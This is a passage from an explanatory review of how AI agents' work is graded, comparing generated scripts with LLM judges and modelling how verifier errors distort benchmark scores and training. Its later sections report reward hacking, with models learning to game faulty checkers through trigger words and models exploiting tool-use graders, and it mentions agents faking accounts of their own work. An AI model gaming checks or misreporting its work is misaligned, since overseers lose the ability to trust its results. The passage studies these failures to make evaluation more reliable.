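In *Who Grades the Graders?*, Shi, Sharma and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, a company that builds training tasks for agents, measured how much generated scripts can overlook. They had coding models write 603 scripts to grade office work such as spreadsheets and financial memos. All 603 gave the reference answer full marks. For 38 tasks, the researchers then changed the most important number in the finished document, and none of the 38 scripts failed the altered version. Twenty-five still gave it full marks. The other 13 marked the item wrong but took only 0.4% to 10.7% off the total, because the score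 was a weighted average of many items. These results are more a reason to test scripts on near-misses than to use a judge, since code can easily compare numbers. Code is much less suited to deciding whether an email is polite or a chart is readable.

### How judges go wrong

An LLM judge can handle wording and context, but its verdicts are less stable. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use, has one judge for all of its tasks, which compares the agent's answer with a list of factual claims. Zhang and colleagues tested this judge on 500 tasks with inputs whose correct verdict they knew:

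| Input | What the judge should do | Tasks on which it did not |
|---|---|---|
| The reference claims, word for word | mark every claim as met | 25 |
| The same input twice | give the same verdict | 72 |
| A correct paraphrase of the reference | pass it | 47 |
| Numbers 4% off | pass them | 100 |
| Numbers 6% off | fail them | 40 |

The judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks, or 14%, although the researchers had set its temperature to zero, which is meant to remove chance from a model's choice of words. The judge may have rejected some of the 47 paraphrases because of this instability rather than the change of wording, since it also rejected some of the original claims. The last two rows test the 5% tolerance stated in the judge's instructions, a rule that code would apply correctly every time.

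Shi and colleagues saw similar instability when they gave their production judge three identical copies of one piece of work. It returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175.

A judge may also give credit for work it cannot check. In another of their tests, the software passed the judge the text and tables of the reference answer, a financial memo, but left out the charts. The judge marked the chart items correct while writing that it could not verify them, yet it gave the memo only 0.5 overall. When the researchers added a model that could read the charts, the score rose to 0.98. The new judge also caught an agent's chart that showed a loss as a gain.

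A judge may also accept the agent's account of its own work in the trajectory, which Zhang and colleagues regard as the easiest evidence to fake.

Wei and colleagues compared both methods with human verdicts on the 120 desktop tasks they had used to check their repaired scripts. The scripts matched the human verdict on 113 tasks and the judge on 95. The gap was narrower on individual requirements, at 97.3% against 92.2%, but one wrong item can change the verdict on a whole task. The scripts read the application's stored data, while the judge had to infer the result from the screen, where a nearly complete task can look complete and a terminal window shows only part of the output. The comparison favours scripts because the benchmark consists of tasks whose results the applications record.

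### Code as evidence for the judge

Agent World Model combines the two by having code collect the facts and a judge give the verdict. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe the system, which consists of 1,000 generated environments with 10,000 tasks. It differs from *Agent-World*, which grades each task with either a script or a judge. Grading works as follows:

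1. When a task is generated, a model writes a function for it, along with a description of what success and failure would look like in the database.
2. After an attempt, the function compares the database before and after, and returns a set of facts instead of a verdict.
3. A judge, OpenAI's GPT-5, reads these facts together with the task, the description and the trajectory.
4. The judge chooses one of four labels: completed, partially completed, agent error or environment error. The rewards are 1, 0.1, 0 and 0.

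One task is to add the song "Blinding Lights" to a playlist called "Driving Vibes". The function reports whether the song and the playlist exist, how many tracks the playlist had before and after, which tracks are new, and whether the song is one of them.

In one case, the agent has to create a routine and runs into a fault in the environment. The database is the same before and after, so a script that requires a change would fail the run. But the trajectory shows that the requested routine was already in place, so the judge marks the task as completed.

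In the second case, the agent has to add a session to an event. A misleading error leads it to create a duplicate of the event and add the session there. These calls succeed, so a judge with only the trajectory could easily pass the run. But the function reports that the original event has not changed, and the judge fails the run.

The judge can overrule the code. It is told to mark an attempt "completed" only if the database confirms it, but also that the code's results may be empty or wrong and that it should not rely on them fully. This lets the judge credit the run with the routine, but a persuasive trajectory could also lead it to dismiss a correct database check.

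#### What the comparison measured

Wang, Xu and colleagues compared the combined method with a judge alone and code alone by training agents with each method and testing them on other benchmarks: BFCLv3, which tests function calls, τ²-bench, and MCP-Universe, which uses real tool servers. They did not measure how often each method gave the right verdict. The agents were Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The table gives their scores, with τ²-bench scored on one attempt per task.

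| Benchmark | Model | Untrained | Judge alone | Code alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCLv3 | 4B | 54.92 | 51.92 | 55.66 | 64.50 |
| BFCLv3 | 8B | 53.83 | 55.46 | 60.00 | 65.94 |
| BFCLv3 | 14B | 61.25 | 65.44 | 65.04 | 70.18 |
| τ²-bench | 4B | 15.83 | 15.65 | 14.93 | 22.57 |
| τ²-bench | 8B | 26.44 | 26.44 | 29.59 | 33.45 |
| τ²-bench | 14B | 36.69 | 31.03 | 29.50 | 39.03 |
| MCP-Universe | 4B | 6.15 | 6.70 | 6.15 | 6.70 |
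| MCP-Universe | 8B | 6.70 | 10.62 | 5.59 | 11.17 |
| MCP-Universe | 14B | 8.38 | 10.62 | 8.38 | 12.29 |

The combined method is best in eight of the nine rows and ties in the other. The paper also says that the judge alone performs worst, but in its own results the judge alone scores higher than code alone in six of the nine rows.

The advantage of the combined method may come partly from its reward scheme as well as from better verdicts. Agents trained with it received a small reward for partial completion, while those trained with the code-only version received either 1 or 0.

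To test stability, the researchers gave three other models the facts found by the code and had each judge 100 trajectories five times. The five verdicts were not unanimous on 9.2% of trajectories with GPT-5.1, 18.0% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 23.7% with Qwen3.5. A judge with database evidence can therefore still give different verdicts on the same trajectory. The test does not measure accuracy, because a judge can make the same mistake five times.

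The judge cost about $1.80 per training step of up to 1,024 attempts, or roughly a fifth of a cent per attempt. Shi and colleagues still list slowness and expense among the drawbacks of using judges in training. Their judges have to examine spreadsheets, slides and drawings, while those in Agent World Model read only text.

### Separate verifiers in MultiVerse

Yang and colleagues divide the grading among four verifiers, and an attempt succeeds only if it passes every one that applies. One verifier is code, and the other three are LLM judges. Each judge gives three separate judgments and takes the majority. To check the judges, human reviewers examined 200 attempts by ten models.

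| Verifier | What it reads | Agreement with reviewers | Wrong work passed | Correct work failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | final databases | not part of this audit | – | – |
| Judge of database changes | the agent's changes and those of the reference solution | 97.5% | 5 of 86 | 0 of 114 |
| Judge of the final reply | the closing message and a reference reply | 92% | 6 of 38 | 2 of 62 |
| Judge of instructions | the trajectory, the database changes and the replies | 100% | 0 of 47 | 0 of 53 |

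The judges also receive the user's request and any criteria written for the task. Only the judge of instructions receives the trajectory, so the agent's claims to have finished cannot mislead the judge of database changes.

The separation also shows why an attempt failed. In one task, the agent must find an album, send its link to the right group chat, and then confirm completion in a single sentence without summarising what it did. GLM 5.2 sent the correct link but recounted its steps to the user. Both database verifiers passed the attempt, and the other two verifiers failed it.

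Code and a judge can each check part of a single requirement. In a bakery task, the agent has to record an order for six bread rolls and 24 croissants. In the cell for rolls, the code accepts 6 or 6.0 and rejects any other number. If the cell contains text such as "six", the code accepts it provisionally and the judge interprets it. For free-form messages, the code may check only that the agent sent one, while the judge reads the content.

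In the audit, the judges were more likely to pass wrong work than to fail correct work, while most generated scripts were more likely to fail correct work. Some of the judges' errors occurred because the judge lacked the evidence to check a claim. The judge failed two correct replies, both because the agent had given the answer earlier in the conversation and the judge read only the closing message. Voting among three judgments did not help. A single judgment agreed with the reviewers just as often on database changes and instructions, and slightly more often on final replies, at 93%. Three judgments based on the same incomplete evidence are likely to share a mistake.

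Correcting the judges' errors would change the overall result of eight of the 200 attempts. Six would change from success to failure and two from failure to success, lowering the success rate from 44% to 42%. The true error may be larger, because the reviewers saw the judge's verdict and explanation when deciding, which could have made them more likely to agree.

An earlier check of disagreements gives that concern some support. In a first evaluation of 19,850 attempts, the code failed 561 attempts that the judge of database changes passed, and the judge failed 998 that the code passed. A language model reviewed a sample of each group, and its estimates imply that the code was wrong in about 415 of the 561 cases and the judge in about 523 of the 998. The judge's estimated 523 errors amount to 2.6% of all attempts, or about five in every 200, whereas the human audit found no case in which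 this judge had failed correct work. Yang and colleagues used the disagreements to find overly strict code, corrected it, and rechecked the saved attempts.

### Dividing the work

Shi and colleagues start with criteria written by professionals and turn each one that code can decide accurately into a code check. A language model judges the rest, after a person has confirmed that it receives all the evidence it needs. Before using a new code check, they run it on a defective piece of work. Their checks agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items that the judge had passed. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a check that passed everything would have agreed on 100% of those items.

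The form of the question also affects a judge's verdicts. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, a judge that graded general statements about a call reached the same verdict as the code on 76 of 88 calls. When given explicit checks and the evidence for each, agreement rose to 85 calls. Over 744 individual checks, two judges agreed with the code on about 99%. These figures measure agreement, not accuracy, and both the code and the judges made mistakes. One judge gave a verdict that contradicted the evidence quoted to support it.

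These results suggest a rule: code decides a requirement if the environment records the result and the task fixes what counts as correct, and a judge decides if the requirement depends on the meaning or quality of something the agent wrote. Suppose the owner in the March orders example also asks the agent to email each affected customer a polite explanation:

| Requirement | Who decides | Evidence |
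|---|---|---|
| Orders 101 and 104 are cancelled and the others are unchanged | code | the orders before and after |
| The refunds cover both orders and are for the right amounts | code | new refund records |
| The reported total is $300.50 | code, after a judge extracts the figure if the reply is free text | the closing message |
| Each affected customer gets one email, and nobody else does | code | new records of sent mail |
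| The emails are polite and give the right reason | judge | the text of the emails and the owner's request |

Failing any essential requirement should fail the whole attempt, so that an average cannot hide the error as it did in the Scale test.

When the script and the judge disagree, someone should first check for a tool fault. If the environment prevented the agent from finishing, the attempt should receive no verdict and be run again. Otherwise, someone should check the saved final state, because the estimates from MultiVerse give no reason to side automatically with either verifier. The database still takes priority over the agent's account, so an attempt fails if the agent reports a refund that the shop never recorded. But the script may have misread the database. If the judge points to a store-credit payment in a table that the script never reads, and the task allows store credit, the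 attempt passes and the script needs repair.

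## What verifier errors do to benchmark scores and to training

A benchmark score is the share of attempts that the verifier passes, which can differ from the share that succeed. The formula used earlier for the task filter links the two. If p is the share that truly succeed, the verifier passes a fraction TPR of those attempts and a fraction 1 − TNR of the others, so the measured pass rate q is:

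q = p × TPR + (1 − p) × (1 − TNR)

On VerifierBench, GPT-6 Astra's scripts had a TPR of 0.674 and a TNR of 0.946. If scripts with these rates graded an agent that truly succeeds half the time, its score would be:

0.5 × 0.674 + 0.5 × 0.054 = 0.364, or 36.4%

An agent that always succeeded would score 67.4%, and one that never succeeded would score 5.4%. The score is right only at a true success rate of about 14%, where the two kinds of error cancel out. It is too high for agents below that rate and too low for those above it. A lenient verifier with a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0.9 would instead overstate the success rate of an agent that succeeds half the time, scoring it 55%.

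Published scores rarely come with the information needed to tell these cases apart. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of the automatic checkers used in training models on mathematics, notes that an accuracy figure depends on the checker's configuration, which researchers almost never report. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes an audit of four configurations of common maths checkers. When tested on the same correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms, the four configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

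### Recovering the true success rate

If the error rates are known, rearranging the formula gives the true success rate:

p = (q − (1 − TNR)) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

For the score of 36.4%, this is (0.364 − 0.054) / 0.620 = 0.5.

The correction also widens the score's margin of error, by a factor of 1.6 when the divisor is 0.62. On the state tasks in VerifierBench, where the 19 models' scripts average a TPR of 0.277 and a TNR of 0.852, the divisor is only 0.129 and the margin becomes almost eight times as wide. The corrected score is also sensitive to errors in the TPR and TNR. If the true TPR were 0.75 instead of 0.674, a score of 36.4% would mean a true success rate of 44.5%.

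If two agents face the same error rates, the difference between their scores is:

q_A − q_B = (p_A − p_B) × (TPR + TNR − 1)

A true gap of 10 points therefore shrinks to 6.2 points with GPT-6 Astra's rates. The better agent still scores higher on average, but confirming its lead takes roughly 2.6 times as many attempts, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the measured gap.

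### When a script suits one agent better

Agents do not always face the same error rates. Suppose agent A usually refunds several orders in one payment, as the shop allows, while many of the scripts expect a separate refund for each order. Agent B usually issues separate refunds. In this invented example, the scripts pass 5% of both agents' wrong attempts:

| Agent | True success rate | TPR on its work | Calculation | Score |
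|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 | 32% |
| B | 50% | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 | 47.5% |

The worse agent leads by 15.5 points. A would need a TPR of about 0.76 on its own work just to draw level.

Correcting both scores with a shared TPR makes the mistake worse. With the average TPR of 0.7, the formula gives success rates of 41.5% for A and 65.4% for B. With each agent's own TPR, it gives the correct rates of 60% and 50%. Earlier sections described a real case of the same kind, in which a check on browser traffic failed to recognise posts made by an agent that wrote programs.

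More runs reduce only the error that comes from chance, such as an agent succeeding on one attempt and failing on the next. A script that rejects combined refunds will reject them on every run. After 1,000 attempts by each agent, B's lead is 15.5 points with a margin of error of about 4 points, so the extra runs only add confidence in the wrong ranking.

Scripts that reject everything also cap the score. In Yin and colleagues' GPT-6 Astra batch, 75 of the 222 scripts did so. If those scripts also rejected every real attempt, an agent that completed all the tasks correctly could not score above 147/222, or 66%, however many times it ran. Adding tasks helps only if the new scripts do not share the old ones' faults.

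Reading a sample of failed attempts is more useful. Agent A's 68 failures include 30 that are correct work, while B's 52.5 include 5. A reviewer who read 50 failed attempts by each agent would expect to find about 22 false failures for A and five for B. Finding false passes requires reading attempts that passed.

### How a wrong verdict affects training

In training, each verdict also changes how the agent behaves later. *Agent-World* and many other systems use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The agent attempts the same task several times, eight in *Agent-World*, and the training software compares each attempt's reward with those of the rest of the group:

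advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes the choices in an attempt more likely if the attempt's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The table shows the advantages that four scripts would produce for the same eight attempts at the March orders, assuming the shop allows combined refunds.

| Attempts | Sound script | Requires separate refunds | Checks only the reported total | Fails everything |
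|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 correct, with separate refunds | +0.77 | +1.29 | +0.58 | 0 |
| 2 correct, with one combined refund | +0.77 | −0.77 | +0.58 | 0 |
| 1 that reports $300.50 but changes nothing | −1.29 | −0.77 | +0.58 | 0 |
| 2 that report a wrong total | −1.29 | −0.77 | −1.73 | 0 |

The agent learns nothing from a script that passes or fails every attempt, because every reward equals the group mean. Such a script wastes computing time but doesn't push the agent in the wrong direction.

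The script that requires separate refunds gives a correct combined refund the same score as doing nothing, so the agent learns to avoid combined refunds. The script that checks only the total rewards the false claim as much as the real work.

The two errors differ more in the simpler method that Zhou and colleagues used for their main results, where the agent learns to imitate the attempts that pass and ignores the rest. A false failure then only removes a good example, while a false pass still adds a bad one.

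### Random errors mostly slow learning

Much of the research on imperfect rewards assumes random errors, meaning that the verifier flips each verdict with a fixed probability, whatever the attempt looks like. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO should respond. The result depends on J = TPR + TNR − 1, the same factor that shrinks the difference between two agents' scores. If w is the share of wrong answers, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the learning rate, then in the simplest case:

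dw/dt = −η × (J / σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

When J is positive, wrong answers become rarer. When J is zero, the model drifts without improving, and when J is negative, it gets worse. The formula also implies that a model cannot start to learn if it never succeeds (w = 1), because it produces no correct attempts to reinforce.

To test this, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on 10,239 Python problems and randomly flipped some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

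| J | Correct work failed | Wrong work passed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

In the two rows with a J of 0.3, false passes did more harm than false failures, probably because the model was usually wrong at the start. At that accuracy, if a verifier passes all of the model's correct attempts and 70% of its wrong ones, about five in six of the rewarded attempts are wrong, whereas a verifier that makes only false failures rewards only correct attempts. The theory predicts that false failures do more harm late in training, when the model is nearly always right, but the experiment ended long before that.

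Other experiments also found that models can still learn when a good deal of the error is random. Gupta and Joshi describe one in which flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final score on a maths benchmark only from 75.9% to 72.0%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J was still 0.4. The effect also depends on how the errors are grouped. Gupta and Joshi report that in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual attempts lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7.

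Random errors can also lower the success rate a model finally reaches. Training often penalizes a model for moving too far from the original model, as in *Agent-World*. The equations of Rad and colleagues predict that, with this penalty, a noisier verifier lowers the final success rate even with unlimited training.

### Errors that an agent can learn to exploit

Verification scripts tend to repeat their errors, rejecting the same valid method or accepting the same shortcut every time, so an agent can learn from the pattern.

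In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested such patterns on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which software can check perfectly. They added one fault at a time to a perfect checker and trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B.

One faulty checker rejected correct answers that contained a particular formatting mark. The models stopped using the mark and then learned normally, reaching about the same final level as with a perfect checker. False passes did more damage:

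- **Answers close to the right number:** The models improved and then stalled. By about step 50 the checker was passing nearly every attempt, so there was little left to learn from.
- **Any answer containing "Certainly":** The models began their answers with the word and mostly kept their reasoning sound, but they stalled too.
- **Any answer containing "python":** The models wrote text that looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number, and forgot how to do the sums.

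Gupta and Joshi give the final success rates as 85.6% with a perfect checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python".

The outcome depended on how often the model already used the trigger and how much more reward it earned by using it, not on the checker's initial error rate. A trigger that worked only half the time was not worth learning. Training could collapse even when the checker initially passed very little wrong work, so measuring a script's TPR and TNR before training is not enough to show that the script is safe to train on.

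False failures can be harmful. A model loses nothing by giving up a formatting mark, because it can express the same answer in another way. But when the checker rejected correct answers in English, a model switched to Chinese. Gupta and Joshi also report that progress stalled when false failures covered a whole domain. An agent trained on a script that forbids a harmless lookup, like the banking script described earlier, could learn to skip a step that a real bank would want. Yin and colleagues warn that scripts used to select training data could repeatedly exclude legitimate strategies in this way, though they did not train an agent to test this.

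Faults that researchers find in existing verifiers have often had milder effects than the ones they introduce deliberately. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied the false passes of a test suite for basic Python problems. According to Gupta and Joshi, these false passes inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.20. The share of false passes did not grow over 800 training steps, so the model apparently never learned to produce them. In another study, correcting a maths checker's false failures raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

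The experiments consistently show that false passes are more dangerous than false failures when the agent can learn to produce them. Most errors in generated scripts are false failures, but one loophole that an agent can reliably exploit may do more damage than many of these. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 13 leading models on tool-use tasks graded by scripts, in which the models exploited the grader in up to 22.3% of cases. Strengthening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing genuine success.

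A rising reward does not show whether an agent is giving more correct answers or more wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information available during training is, in general, not enough to detect these wrong answers. They propose auditing some attempts independently and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, this reduced accepted wrong answers and increased correct ones.

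Almost all of this evidence comes from short maths and programming problems, and 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies of verification for agents. The closest is the Agent World Model comparison described earlier, which did not measure the graders' accuracy.

### What training on generated scripts has achieved

Zhou and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write tasks and scripts, attempt the tasks, and learn from the attempts that passed. Using 800 tasks and 12,000 recorded attempts, they raised its average success on existing test tasks from 12.0% to 23.5%:

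| Test tasks | What the generated scripts check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | the answer, by matching | 20.3% | 31.8% |
| Web browsing | the answer, by matching | 16.2% | 44.9% |
| Retail | the database | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| Airline | the database | 2.5% | 4.2% |

About 87% of the total gain came from calculation and web browsing tasks, where the scripts compare the answer with a stored one. The evidence for scripts that check a database is much weaker. The airline figures exclude the 40% of tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

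An earlier method, in which the same model judged its own attempts, averaged only 12.9%. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the scripts either, because in the earlier method the model also wrote its tasks without exploring the environment first.

The filter ablation described earlier measured the quality of the rewards but not their effect on training. Zhou and colleagues did not train an agent on each version of the task format, so nobody knows how much of the improvement depends on the filters.

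Two further experiments suggest that task quality and the choice of examples matter. In the first, training on 800 calculation tasks built with more care gave better results than training on 800 generated ones. In the second, Llama-3.1-8B learned from attempts by the larger Llama-3.1-70B. It reached 32.2% when trained on all the attempts and 27.8% when trained only on those that had passed. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model can learn even from the failed attempts of a much stronger one. Keeping only the passes also left fewer examples, and the verifier may have wrongly failed some good attempts.

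*Agent-World* reports larger gains. Its 8-billion-parameter agent was trained from Qwen3-8B and scored 61.8% on τ²-bench, up from 26.2%, and 8.9% on MCPMark, up from 2.4%. On MCPMark, that is roughly 11 of the 127 tasks instead of three. The τ²-bench figure needs some caution because the agent's scores in the three domains (72.8%, 50.9% and 40.0%) average 54.6%, not 61.8%, whereas the 26.2% for Qwen3-8B is the plain average of its three scores.

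These gains cannot be credited to the scripts alone. Before reinforcement learning, the agent learned to imitate 40,000 trajectories from a version of Doubao-Seed-1.8, another ByteDance model. An LLM judge also supplied the rewards for the simpler chain tasks. The paper shows that scores rise with the number of training environments, but the baseline is the original Qwen3-8B, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the imitation stage from that of the scripts.

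In a further experiment without the 40,000 trajectories, *Agent-World* gave EnvScaler-8B, an agent from another project, two extra rounds of training on new tasks aimed at its weaknesses. Its score rose from 37.9% to 41.6% on τ²-bench and from 9.5% to 15.1% on the database tasks in MCPMark. The experiment still mixes scripts with a judge and has no comparison group that received the same amount of training with other rewards. The method also uses failed attempts to decide where the agent is weak, so a script that rejects correct work could direct more training towards a weakness that doesn't exist.

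A model's scores can rise after training even when the rewards are inaccurate. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model's earlier training data included the benchmark. It is unclear whether tool-using agents show a similar effect.

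A direct test would be to train copies of the same agent on the same tasks, changing only the verifier. Zhang and colleagues have not yet trained an agent with the Veritas scripts, but they plan to use them in a self-improvement loop to find out whether closer agreement with official verdicts leads to better results.
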